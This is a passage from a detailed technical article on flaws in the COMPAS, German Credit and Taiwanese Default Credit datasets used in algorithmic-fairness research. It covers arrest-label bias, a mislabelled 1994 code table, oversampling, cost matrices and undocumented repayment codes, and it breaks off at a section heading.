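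Northpointe's defence also depends on the label. COMPAS passed a test of calibration, meaning that defendants with the same score were rearrested at equal rates across groups. If 7% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, COMPAS would fail a standard regression test of calibration whatever their scores. At 4%, it would fail for some distributions of their scores. In a second test, which compares the groups at each score, 20 hidden recidivists would be enough for it to fail if all of them scored 8. That figure comes from a search for the most damaging placement, and a failed test shows a statistically detectable difference, which may be small.

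The same uncertainty affects measures of accuracy. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen recidivist has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-recidivist, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. COMPAS has a measured AUC of about 0.69 in both groups. If 12% of white defendants are hidden recidivists, the actual AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84.

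Biased labels can also make a fair score look unfair. A risk score built from Pennsylvania sentencing records and tested on 55,031 people appeared badly calibrated by race, but the problem would disappear if about 7% of the white people who reoffended had not been arrested.

These bounds are wide because the method assumes almost nothing about who gets caught. Stronger assumptions would narrow them, but *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which recreates the COMPAS analysis with a more general method, warns that unrealistic ones give a false sense of security. Researchers need evidence on how often police arrest people who commit crimes.

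### What crime reports show about arrests

Researchers have often treated arrests for violent crime as the least biased label, since police have less discretion about whether to make them. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as black or white, and calculated how many led to an arrest.

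| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Overall, police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a black offender. Many critics of arrest data would expect the opposite pattern, which is also the pattern in the scenario above, where all the hidden recidivists are white.

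Much of the gap comes from where the crimes happen. In Memphis, 89% of simple assault offenders were black and 26% of incidents led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, 57% were black and 54% of incidents led to an arrest. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by black offenders and 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowers the statewide arrest rate for black offenders much more.

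It is less clear why police forces with more black offenders make fewer arrests. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data don't show whether victims cooperated. The researchers also ran regressions adjusting for the circumstances of each crime, but the estimated effect of the offender's race changed in size and sign depending on which crimes they included. They concluded that nobody should read the estimate as a causal effect.

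The study's records also omit incidents that never reached the police and mostly count Hispanic people as white, and some forces may report only the cases they solved. Florida was not among the 16 states, so the study can't establish how many people in Broward County the COMPAS file mislabels.

A single correction for "arrest bias" would be a mistake, because ProPublica's label mixes drug charges, for which black people probably face more arrests per offence, with assaults, for which they may face fewer. The net direction of the bias in Broward County is unknown. A model trained on arrests will also badly underestimate reoffending by people who commit rape, because about three in four of the reported rapes in the study led to no arrest.

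### Problems beyond the missing crimes

Bao and colleagues describe several more reasons why results on the file may not carry over to a courtroom.

One problem is selective labels. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the data can't show whether he would have been arrested again if released. If judges release most white defendants but only those black defendants who seem especially safe, the released black defendants will be arrested less often than black defendants as a whole would have been. A model could therefore have equal error rates among released defendants but unequal ones among all defendants, the population it would score if the county used it. Statistical adjustments usually assume that the judge saw nothing relevant beyond what is in the data. That is hard to believe here, since judges hear details of the case and learn about a defendant's family and community.

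ProPublica's file follows people after they leave jail, so it includes some who were detained before trial. But ProPublica required two years out of custody only from people without a new arrest, so a long stay in jail makes those people more likely to be left out. Judges probably detain high scorers more often, so the file may also have too few of them to show how well the highest scores predict new arrests.

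Besides covering too long a period, the label covers the wrong outcomes for a pretrial decision. Under American case law, preventing flight and preventing violent crime are among the few grounds for holding someone before trial. two_year_recid counts nonviolent misdemeanours and leaves out arrests for missing a court date. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) used a sample of 1,000 Broward defendants, of whom 48% had a new arrest of any kind and 11% had one for a violent crime. A model could therefore predict new arrests well and still be of little use to a judge worried about violence.

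A label for missed court dates would have its own faults. Few people who miss court are trying to escape. Many can't get time off work, find childcare or pay for transport, and text message reminders might help them more than jail would. A yes-or-no label can't distinguish them from people who have fled.

Race labels are also uncertain, because officers often assign them in criminal justice records. Bao and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared repeated records of the same people and found officers' descriptions inconsistent for every racial group except black people. The COMPAS categories treat Hispanic as a race separate from white and black, and have no category for Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders. Who counts as "white", the comparison group in most COMPAS papers, may therefore depend on how an official classified a defendant with Cuban parents, for example. Nobody has measured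 how much this would change the published fairness gaps.

The count of prior offences, which is used as a feature, also depends on past policing and charging decisions, in which officers and prosecutors have a lot of discretion. Sandra Mayson, a legal scholar and former public defender in New Orleans, recalled that she could infer little from a black man's three past arrests, because police arrested black men constantly for trivial things, while three arrests of a white man suggested something much worse. If heavy policing raises both a group's prior arrests and its new ones, a model can predict the new arrests from the prior ones and score well, even if the group behaves no differently from others.

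Judges make the final decision even when a risk score is accurate and fair. Some studies suggest that they depart from risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, and more often when the recommendation is to detain. Researchers do not yet know whether this increases or reduces racial disparities in detention. Counties also choose what level of risk counts as dangerous. In one comparison of risk tools, the predicted chance of a new arrest for someone labelled "high-risk" ranged from 10% to 42%. A paper that equalises error rates at a COMPAS score of 5 therefore does so for only one input to the decision, at a threshold that judges might not use.

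### Named defendants in a public file

ProPublica's file lists every defendant's full name and date of birth. Anyone who downloads it can look up a neighbour or job applicant and see a prediction that he would commit a crime.

The court records were already public, and ProPublica needed the names to build the file. The names also let other people check how it matched records. But the file makes thousands of records searchable at once and puts a commercial risk score next to each name. Many of the people with high scores had no new arrest. If a court later seals one of these cases, the copies researchers have already downloaded will not change.

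Most of the prepared versions in software libraries leave out the defendants' names, which are not needed for modeling. The original file includes them, but a researcher who returns to it to apply Barenstein's correction can delete them after loading the data without affecting the results.

### How little the columns predict

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than people with no training. They hired 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of defendants from ProPublica's data, and asked them to guess whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave seven facts, including sex, age, the current charge and criminal history.

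Individual participants were right 62% of the time on average. Their majority answer for each of 1,000 defendants was right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that this difference was not statistically significant. Telling another group of participants the defendants' race barely changed the majority's accuracy, which was 66.5%.

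Dressel and Farid then fitted a logistic regression to the same seven facts. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that its accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. A regression on just two facts, age and the number of previous convictions, did about as well. Rudin and colleagues cite several other studies in which simple models, some short enough for a judge to memorise, matched complicated ones at predicting recidivism.

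They also found that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. The black defendants in the file are younger on average, so any model that treats youth as a risk factor will flag more of them. The gap in false positive rates therefore can't show whether the secret formula is at fault.

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who specialize in risk assessment, criticized the experiment with lay people in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. They objected that participants saw only facts known to predict crime, while a real judge also has to deal with a lot of irrelevant and misleading information. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. A less persuasive objection was that participants might have searched the internet for tips, since they earned a $5 bonus for getting more than 65% right. COMPAS did beat the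 average individual by a small but statistically significant margin.

Lin and colleagues tested the first two objections using 32,250 predictions from 645 participants. They repeated the original task, with and without feedback, and added a version in which participants predicted arrests for violent crime. The last row below shows the score of a rule that predicts no new arrest for anyone.

| Accuracy on Broward County data | Any new arrest | New arrest for violent crime |
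|---|---|---|
| People, with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People, without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 89% |
| Nobody is arrested again | 52% | 89% |

The original result was replicated, even without feedback. For violent crime, people did much worse than COMPAS because they kept predicting too many arrests, even though they had been told the base rate. But COMPAS's 89% accuracy only matched that of predicting that nobody would be arrested, so it is not evidence of skill.

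The stronger evidence for algorithms came from two other states, where the researchers had ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. The extra information helped a new regression model rank people by risk but did little to help the participants. In one of these datasets, the half of the people whom participants ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The share was 74% for an existing risk tool and 80% for the regression model.

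A recent legal article, *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, also rejects the conclusion that lay people need no help from risk assessments. It argues that lay people wrongly expect most people with a recent history of violence to be violent again, which fits the overprediction that Lin and colleagues observed.

Dressel and Farid's result holds for the file they used, but it is a poor guide to prediction in general. ProPublica's columns contain little beyond age, sex and criminal history, and once a model has used those, there is not much left to learn. This seriously limits the file as a benchmark, because a better learning method can improve accuracy only slightly, and a new fairness method that lowers accuracy by only two points may lose most of the accuracy the features added.

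### Whether to keep using the file

Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to use COMPAS as a generic example for testing a new fairness method. They worry that readers will mistake good benchmark results for findings about criminal justice, when the researchers may know very little about how courts work. On several occasions, one of them reviewed papers that treated a "high-risk" prediction as the desirable result for a defendant because the dataset codes a new arrest as 1. They partly blame conferences, which sometimes give authors less than a week to answer reviewers who want another experiment. COMPAS is convenient in that situation because it is free, familiar and quick to download.

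*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts these criticisms but still uses the COMPAS data, so that readers can compare its method with the earlier one it improves on, which had been tested on COMPAS. The paper presents the results only as a technical comparison and states that the dataset has no reliable record of who reoffended.

That defence is reasonable, but it supports only a narrow claim. If two algorithms are meant to equalise error rates on whatever label they receive, researchers can use COMPAS to test which one does so while losing less measured accuracy. They can't use it to test which would treat defendants more fairly, because a model's measured error rates can be equal when its true error rates are not. The comparison would also work just as well on data unrelated to crime, so the defence mostly supports repeating old experiments and gives no reason to start new ones on COMPAS.

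The case for using the file to study COMPAS itself is much better. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) casts doubt on ProPublica's findings but credits the scandal with exposing the problems of secret commercial scores. Outsiders can investigate these problems only if they have real scores for real people. Bao and colleagues criticize papers that use the data to promote a method, but they exempt studies of COMPAS itself.

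For those papers, they suggest well-designed simulations when no suitable real data are available. Researchers who build a simulation decide who reoffends and whom the police catch, so they can calculate the actual error rates as well as the measured ones, although a simulation can't show how a method would perform in Broward County.

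## German Credit: a 1970s loan sample with a wrong code table

German Credit has a more trustworthy label than COMPAS, because a bank knows whether a borrower kept to a loan contract, whereas police never learn about some crimes. Its main fault is in the features. The file went online in 1994 with a code table that gives the wrong meaning for many codes, including the one fairness researchers read as "female". A corrected version has been available since 2019, but papers from 2026 still rely on the old table.

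### From a southern German bank to the UCI repository

The loans date from 1973 to 1975. German statisticians used them for teaching long before research on algorithmic fairness began. A textbook by Fahrmeir, Hamerle and Tutz covered them in 1984, and the University of Munich later put them in its public data archive. R Documentation's *Credit Default Data*, which describes a copy of the Munich file, dates the sample to the end of the 1970s. Both dates can be right, since a bank has to wait until a loan ends before classifying it as good or bad.

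Hans Hofmann, a statistician at the University of Hamburg, introduced the data to computer scientists. Szepannek and Lübke (2021), in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, trace the UCI file to StatLog, a project that compared machine learning algorithms, and to Hofmann's 1990 article on assessing borrowers with decision trees. They add that banks rarely share their own data, which helps explain why so many credit-scoring studies use this file.

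The UCI repository received the file on November 16, 1994, in two versions. One has Hofmann's 20 features, and the other has 24 features that Strathclyde University produced by converting everything to numbers. Neither came with an explanation of how the bank had collected the data.

Ulrike Grömping, a statistician in Berlin, compared the UCI file with the Munich version and other German sources. On November 28, 2019, she donated a corrected file, South German Credit, to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. According to its page there, the older file has "severe errors in the coding information". An updated version followed in 2020.

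### What the 20 features record

Each of the 1,000 rows describes one loan and the person who took it out. The corrected documentation sorts the features roughly as follows.

| Kind of feature | Features |
|---|---|
| Quantities in their original units | Loan duration in months, age in years |
| Quantity after an unknown transformation | Loan amount |
| Quantities that survive only as bands | Time with current employer, instalment as a share of disposable income, time at present address, number of loans at this bank, number of dependants |
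| Ordered categories | Most valuable property, job |
| Other categories | Checking account, credit history, purpose of the loan, savings, sex and marital status, other debtors or guarantors, other instalment plans, housing |
| Yes or no | Telephone, foreign worker |

The old documentation lists seven features as numerical, but four of them are coded in bands. For example, a 2 for "number of existing credits" means two or three loans, and a 4 for "present residence since" means seven years or more.

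The loan amounts have been put through an unknown monotonic transformation, which preserves their order but not necessarily their ratios. They run from 250 to 18,424 and look like Deutschmarks, but a borrower listed at 4,000 did not necessarily borrow twice as much as one listed at 2,000. A decision tree that only compares amounts with a cutoff can still use them, but they can't be used to calculate sums of money. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis et al., 2026) calculates a lender's profit on each loan from its amount, its duration and an interest rate. Its theorems don't depend on those figures, but the profits it plots for German Credit are not ones the bank could have earned.

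Most of the remaining codes are points. The University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, a German-language guide that reproduces the Munich code table, says the point values reflect the judgment of experienced loan officers. A higher number usually means an answer the officers considered safer. For instalments, 4 points mean less than 20% of disposable income and 1 point means 35% or more, so anyone who reads the column as an ordinary rate would get the order backwards. If a recourse program recommended lowering the "installment rate" from 4 to 2, the borrower would have to spend at least 25% of her disposable income on the loan instead of less than 20%.

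### Which loans are in the file

The 1,000 loans went through two selections. The first was the bank's choice of whom to lend to, so the labels are selective, covering only applicants who received a loan. Each label records whether the borrower then kept to the contract. Gupta and colleagues instead describe the rows as "credit applications" labelled by whether the applicant is considered creditworthy.

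This selection can distort comparisons between groups. Of the 37 foreign workers in the file, 4 (11%) had bad loans, compared with 31% of everyone else. The data don't show whether foreign workers in 1970s Germany were careful borrowers, the bank lent only to those with unusually secure jobs, or the difference is due to chance in such a small group.

The second selection oversampled bad loans, taking 300 bad and 700 good to give a model enough of each to learn from. According to Szepannek and Lübke, the original sources put the real share of bad loans at about 5%. The odds of a bad loan are therefore 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 in the file and 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 at the bank, so a bad loan was about eight times as likely as a good one to enter the file.

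A model trained on the file overstates the odds of a bad loan by this factor in every prediction, and its positive predictive value is too high for the same reason. If it predicts a 50% chance of a bad loan, the borrower's odds are 1 in the file but about 1/8 at the bank, which is a probability of 11%. Researchers can correct both measures by dividing their odds by the factor. The true and false positive rates need no correction if the sampling within the good and bad loans was random.

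### How the code table went wrong

The two code tables differ as follows for the attributes "sex and marital status" and "foreign worker". The labels come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for the 1994 file and from the corrected documentation. The counts are calculated from the percentages in the Hamburg guide.

| Code | Old label | Corrected label | People | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
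| A91 | Male, divorced or separated | Male, divorced or separated | 50 | 20 |
| A92 | Female, divorced, separated or married | Female and not single, or male and single | 310 | 109 |
| A93 | Male, single | Male, married or widowed | 548 | 146 |
| A94 | Male, married or widowed | Female, single | 92 | 25 |
| A95 | Female, single | Not in use | 0 | 0 |
| A201 | Foreign worker | Not a foreign worker | 963 | 296 |
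| A202 | Not a foreign worker | Foreign worker | 37 | 4 |

According to the old code table, none of the bank's 1,000 borrowers was an unmarried woman and 96% were foreign workers, either of which might have made a reader suspicious.

Comparing the German and English tables suggests how the first error happened. The German table lists the five categories of sex and marital status in the same order as the earlier English table, but assigns them the points 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. Whoever wrote the English table seems to have ignored the points and numbered the categories from 1 to 5. As a result, the first label is correct, the second is incomplete because code 2 also covers the third category, and the last three labels each have a code that is one too high.

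The same thing seems to have happened to most of the other mislabelled features. For checking accounts, the German list begins with overdrawn accounts (2 points) and ends with people who have no account (1 point). In the old English table, overdrawn accounts became A11 and people without an account became A14. Loan purposes shifted by one place, because "other" comes last in the German list but has the code 0. This shift left a trace in the old English table, where someone wrote "does not exist?" beside A47, labelled "vacation". In the German table, code 7 stands for education, and no loan in the file has that code.

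The foreign worker variable is an exception. Both tables list "yes" first, so the order of the list can't explain the mistake. The codes in Hofmann's file reverse those in the Munich file, but the labels stayed the same.

By Szepannek and Lübke's count, 11 of the 20 features needed correcting. Seven had wrong labels, and the other four are quantities recorded in bands, which the old table presents as ordinary numbers.

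### Why nobody can recover borrowers' sex

The loan officers' scheme gave 2 points both to single men and to women who were married, separated or divorced. The file stores only the points, so both groups have the code A92, and nothing else in the file distinguishes them.

The Munich table gives separate percentages for the two groups that share code A92, which show that 204 of the 310 people with that code were single men and 106 were women. Adding the 92 single women gives 198 women and 802 men in the whole file, though these totals may be slightly off because the table has no category for widows. The totals don't show which of the A92 rows are women.

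The misreading affects comparisons between women and men because a researcher using the old code table counts everyone coded A92 as a woman and everyone else as a man.

| | Old table: women | Old table: men | German table: women | German table: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 310 | 690 | 198 | 802 |
| Bad loans | 109 | 191 | 59 | 241 |
| Share of bad loans | 35.2% | 27.7% | 29.8% | 30.0% |

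Under the old table, women have a considerably larger share of bad loans than men, but under the German table the two shares are practically equal. The apparent difference comes mainly from 204 single men whom the old table codes as women, 37% of whom had bad loans. The old table also codes 92 single women as men, so it records the wrong sex for 296 people.

This matters because fairness measures conflict only when base rates differ between groups. Researchers who use the old codes find different base rates for "women" and "men", so they have to give up some equality on one measure to get more on another. With the correct sexes, the base rates would have been almost equal, and the measures would have barely conflicted.

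Dropping all 310 people with A92 would still not allow a comparison by sex alone, because the remaining 92 women are all single and the remaining 598 men are all married, widowed, separated or divorced. Comparing their bad-loan shares, 27% for the women and 28% for the men, would measure marital status as much as sex.

Szepannek and Lübke replaced the column with an invented one. They labeled borrowers with the two safer kinds of checking account as women and the rest as men, then switched some labels at random to weaken the link between group and account type. This let them know how strong the link was. When it was moderately strong, their correction cut an index of the difference in acceptance rates from 0.32 to 0.04 without making the model less accurate on the test data. Because the labels are artificial, the experiment provides no evidence about how the bank treated women, and they don't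 claim that it does.

### Papers that still count women

Fabris and colleagues complained in 2022 that many fairness papers still extracted sex from this column years after the correction. Their examples include the survey by Le Quy and colleagues, which splits the column into separate features for sex and marital status and reports that all the studies it covers use sex as the protected attribute.

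*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) illustrates its method on "310 women and 690 men", with 109 and 191 defaults, which are exactly the counts for A92 and for everyone else. The paper concludes that several of its credit-scoring models treat women unfairly, but the difference in treatment it found is between a group that is two-thirds single men and a group that includes all the single women in the file.

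The practice has continued into 2026. Gupta and colleagues count "male single" and "male divorced/separated" as men, and "female single" and "female divorced/separated" as women. According to the corrected table, the people they count as men are men, though most are married or widowed. The people they count as women are again the A92 group, since nobody has the code for "female single". They don't mention "male married/widowed", the old label for the single women. In one experiment they assume that women gain more than men from a loan they go on to repay, so most of the people who get this extra benefit are single men.

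*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) compares how much rejected people in two groups would have to change to be approved. For German Credit, Cavus and Yardimci call the privileged group "Male Single" and the unprivileged one "Female / Non-Single". "Male single" is the old label for code A93, and the corrected label is "male, married or widowed". If they used A93 to define the privileged group, the single men are in the unprivileged group, which would be 56% male in the full file. The corrected file has no code for single men alone, so switching to it would not give them the group they named.

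Even sources close to the German literature disagree on how many women are in the sample. *Credit Score Data From a South German Bank*, the documentation of a software package named after Fahrmeir, reports 402 women and 598 men. Reading A94 correctly as single women but still treating everyone with A92 as female gives the same totals.

The old table is still in use partly because it is easier to find than the correction. The UCI page for the 1994 file still shows the old labels, while the warning about them is on the page for the new file. WU Vienna's *Description of the German credit dataset* reproduces the old documentation in full. OpenML offers a copy that replaces the codes with words such as "male single", so users have no code to look up. Some packages have switched to the corrected version. R Documentation's *German Credit Data* describes a version with Grömping's corrections, and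 *South German Credit Data*, from April 2026, points users to the 2020 update.

### Which results survive the errors

The errors in the old table don't invalidate every paper that used it. A model fitted on the raw codes doesn't use the table's descriptions of them. It learns that people with code A14 seldom have bad loans, which is true whatever A14 means. Correcting the table therefore doesn't change the model's predictions, accuracy or error rates, or a finding that one algorithm predicts better than another on this file.

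The wrong code table invalidates explanations of a model's predictions, because they use the table's labels. Its errors are worse than random ones, since several of them present a sign of good credit as a sign of bad credit.

| Code | Old label | Corrected label | People | Share of bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A11 | Checking account overdrawn | No checking account | 274 | 49% |
| A14 | No checking account | At least 200 DM in the account, or salary paid in for at least a year | 394 | 12% |
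| A30 | No earlier loans, or all repaid on time | Late payments in the past | 40 | 63% |
| A34 | Critical account, or loans at other banks | All earlier loans at this bank repaid on time | 293 | 17% |
| A65 | Savings unknown or none | Savings of at least 1,000 DM | 183 | 17% |

With the old labels, borrowers with no checking account, no known savings or a critical credit history appear safer than average. A recourse program using this table might advise someone to close a checking account. Someone inspecting the model might conclude that it had learned nonsense, when it had learned that people with money in the bank tend to repay their loans.

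The mislabeled features are also the ones that matter most. Szepannek and Lübke built their final scorecard on the corrected data, and it uses only five features: checking account, duration, purpose, credit history and savings. The old table mislabels all of them except duration.

Oddly, under the corrected labels, 44% of people with real estate had bad loans, compared with 21% of people with no known property. Under the old labels, real estate owners were the safest group. Szepannek and Lübke saw no business reason for the corrected pattern and left the feature out. The corrected labels match the loan officers' scoring, which gave real estate the most points, as one would expect, but the repayment record doesn't fit that scoring. Perhaps owners had more bad loans because they took out larger ones, but nobody can rule out a further mistake in the German sources.

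Group comparisons by sex or foreign-worker status are invalid, as are the explanations. A method that equalises error rates between A92 and everyone else may still work as designed, and a paper can report that as a technical result, much as with COMPAS, but it can't claim that the method made lending fairer to women.

### What the cost matrix does to accuracy

The 1994 documentation includes a cost matrix, a table that assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake, and states that the dataset "requires" its use. The penalty is 5 for approving someone whose loan turns out bad, 1 for turning down someone who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision.

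A bank that approves all 1,000 borrowers makes 300 mistakes at a cost of 5 each, for a total of 1,500. A bank that rejects everyone makes 700 mistakes at a cost of 1 each, for a total of 700. Rejecting everyone therefore has the lower cost, even though it is right only 30% of the time and approving everyone is right 70% of the time.

So a paper that reports only accuracy leaves out what a lender would need to know. Gupta and colleagues trained a neural network that reached 98% accuracy on the training rows and 72% on the test rows, two points better than approving everyone. (Accuracy is not their main concern, and they argue that researchers should judge decisions by their consequences.) At 72%, a model would make 280 mistakes on 1,000 loans. If m of these are bad loans that it approved, the cost is

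5m + (280 − m) = 280 + 4m

This stays below 700 only if m is less than 105. A model with 72% accuracy could therefore cost anywhere from 280 to 1,400, and it beats rejecting everyone only if it catches nearly two-thirds of the bad loans.

The matrix also implies a cutoff. If p is the probability that a loan will go bad, approving it has an expected cost of 5p and rejecting it has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the lender should reject it when p is above 1/6, about 17%. Many papers use 50% without comment, which treats both mistakes as equally costly.

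Not everyone should switch to a 17% cutoff, though, because the file oversamples bad loans. Among 1,000 loans with the bank's real share of 5% bad ones, approving everyone would cost 50 × 5 = 250 and rejecting everyone would cost 950, so rejecting everyone costs less only in the file. If the 5-to-1 costs describe the bank's actual business, the right cutoff is a true probability of 1/6, or odds of 0.2. Oversampling raises those odds to about 1.6 in the file, which is a predicted probability of 62%. The usual 50% cutoff is much closer to that than 17% is.

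The documentation doesn't explain where the 5 came from or whether it accounts for the oversampling. Szepannek and Lübke chose their own cutoffs instead of using the matrix. They first tried the file's average risk of 30%, noted that this would turn away unrealistically many customers, and repeated the analysis at 50%. Researchers can avoid most of the difficulty by reporting how many bad loans the model approved and how many good ones it rejected, so that readers can weight the two errors themselves. Readers can then include the harm to people who were refused but would have repaid, which the matrix ignores.

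### Age as the remaining protected attribute

Sex is unavailable and the sample has only 37 foreign workers, so age is the one protected attribute that researchers can still use. It is recorded in years, the old code table describes it correctly, and nobody has transformed it. The Hamburg guide gives enough detail to calculate the share of bad loans by age.

| Age | People | Bad loans | Share of bad loans |
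|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or under | 190 | 80 | 42% |
| 26 to 39 | 511 | 142 | 28% |
| 40 to 59 | 248 | 65 | 26% |
| 60 or over | 51 | 13 | 25% |

The step comes after age 25, and the share barely changes from there on, which supports the common practice of comparing people aged 25 or under with everyone else. *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) instead compares people aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older, to match the other datasets it uses. This is a poor choice for German Credit because it groups the riskiest borrowers with some of the safest. A model could treat young people harshly and old people generously without either showing in the group's average.

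The difference in base rates between age groups is real, unlike the one between the sexes, so fairness measures conflict again. A model with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups would have a positive predictive value of 63% for borrowers aged 25 or under and 47% for older ones. Researchers can use these age groups to study the conflict in lending data.

Researchers still have to account for how the bank chose its borrowers. The gap between age groups would have been wider among all applicants if loan officers held young people to a stricter standard, and narrower if they were more lenient with them. Researchers can use age to test whether a fairness method works as intended on a real difference between groups. But the 190 young borrowers are now in their seventies, and their records are weak evidence of how a lender today would treat a 22-year-old.

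## Default Credit: Taiwanese card accounts from 2005

Default Credit is 30 times the size of German Credit and about 30 years newer, and it records clients' sex in a separate column. Its weak point is the documentation of monthly repayment status, the feature that contributes most to prediction. The official code table omits two status codes, which make up 21 of the 30 status values in the first five rows.

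### The bank and the card crisis

*The comparisons of data mining techniques for the predictive accuracy of probability* (Yeh and Lien, 2009) uses records from "an important bank" in Taiwan that issued credit cards and cash cards, which let people borrow money but not pay in shops. The features cover April to September 2005, and the label shows whether the client defaulted the following month.

Taiwan was then at the end of a lending boom, which Kang and Ma describe in *Recent episodes of credit card distress in Asia* (*BIS Quarterly Review*, 2007). Financial liberalisation in the early 1990s had doubled the number of banks, and the new banks pursued consumer lending. Card debt grew from 5% of GDP in 2002 to 9% in 2005. Some issuers paid brokers to recruit customers. For a fee, the brokers made applications from people with weak credit look stronger and sent them to several banks at once,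 which got around Taiwan's otherwise sophisticated credit bureau.

The rating agency Fitch dated the first rise in missed payments to the third quarter of 2005, the last three months in the file, and partly blamed the banks' credit scoring models. By January 2006, banks were writing off credit card loans at an annual rate of 14%, up from about 6% in earlier years, according to FinanceAsia's *Taiwan's increasingly dangerous credit-card problem*. More than 400,000 cardholders could not repay their debts, according to Tsinghua University's *Research on Taiwan Consumer Financial Crisis and Its Management*.

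A model trained on these months may therefore work poorly in a calmer year. The crisis also makes good repayment records harder to interpret. Kang and Ma mention reports that some issuers encouraged struggling borrowers to pay off their debts with new cards from other banks, and in return did not report them to the credit bureau. A client who seems to pay on time may have been borrowing elsewhere to do it, which the file would not show because it covers only one bank.

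Yeh and Lien don't explain how the bank defined a default or how it chose the clients. The 22% base rate is too high to be a normal monthly rate of new defaults. If 22% of the remaining clients defaulted every month, only 5% would be left after a year. The label probably includes people who were already behind, unless the sample contains extra defaulters, as German Credit does.

### What the original study found

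Yeh and Lien report 25,000 clients and 5,529 defaults, while the public file has 30,000 clients and 6,636 defaults. Nobody has explained the extra 5,000 clients. If the smaller sample is part of the larger one, the added clients have a default rate of 22%, the same as the others. *fairret* (2023), which presents a way to train fairer models, reports 5,529 defaults among 30,000 clients, mixing the two sets of counts and implying a default rate of 18%.

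The study compared six methods on clients held back from training. Yeh and Lien preferred a measure they call the area ratio. To compute it, they ranked clients from riskiest to safest and plotted how many defaulters a bank would find as it worked down the list. The area ratio is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. It equals 2 × AUC − 1, where AUC is the ranking measure used above for COMPAS.

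| Method | Error rate | Area ratio | AUC | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 16% | 0.45 | 0.725 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression | 18% | 0.44 | 0.720 | 1.23 | 0.79 |
| Discriminant analysis | 26% | 0.43 | 0.715 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Naive Bayes | 21% | 0.53 | 0.765 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Neural network | 17% | 0.54 | 0.770 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Classification tree | 17% | 0.536 | 0.768 | 1.11 | 0.28 |

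The last two columns come from a test of whether the predicted probabilities were right. Yeh and Lien sorted the clients by predicted probability and replaced each client's outcome with the default rate among that client and the 50 neighbours on either side. They then fitted a line relating this smoothed rate to the prediction. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 mean the predictions match the observed rates. Only the neural network came close to both. With naive Bayes, the observed rate rose by only half as much as the prediction, so its high predictions were too high and its low ones too low.

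The smoothed rate, which Yeh and Lien call the "real" probability of default, is an average over 101 people whom the model ranks similarly. The test therefore measures calibration, not any one client's true risk.

They also give the share of non-risky clients as 87.88%, when it should be 77.88%. If their figure were right, predicting that nobody defaults would have an error rate of 12%, lower than those of all six methods. The actual error rate is 22%, and only discriminant analysis does worse.

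Newer methods have not improved much on the 2009 neural network. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, the best of six models, a random forest, reached an AUC of 0.771. The two studies prepared the data differently, but their similar results suggest that these columns contain little further information about who will default.

### The 23 features

The documented codes below come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The ranges and the numbers of men and women come from Le Quy and colleagues, and the numbers of distinct codes come from a copy of the dataset on OpenML.

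| Feature | Columns | Documented values | What the file contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | X1 | New Taiwan dollars, including family members' cards | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Sex | X2 | 1 male, 2 female | 11,888 men, 18,112 women |
| Education | X3 | 1 graduate school, 2 university, 3 high school, 4 others | 7 distinct codes |
| Marital status | X4 | 1 married, 2 single, 3 others | 4 distinct codes |
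| Age | X5 | Years | 21 to 79 |
| Repayment status | X6–X11 | −1 paid duly, 1 to 8 months late, 9 for nine months or more | 10 or 11 distinct codes per month, including −2 and 0 |
| Monthly bill | X12–X17 | New Taiwan dollars | −339,603 to 1,664,089 |
| Monthly payment | X18–X23 | New Taiwan dollars | 0 to 1,684,259 |

The monthly columns run backwards, from September to April. The names of the repayment columns skip PAY_1, going from PAY_0 for September to PAY_2 for August. A negative bill presumably means the client had overpaid.

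### One client's six months

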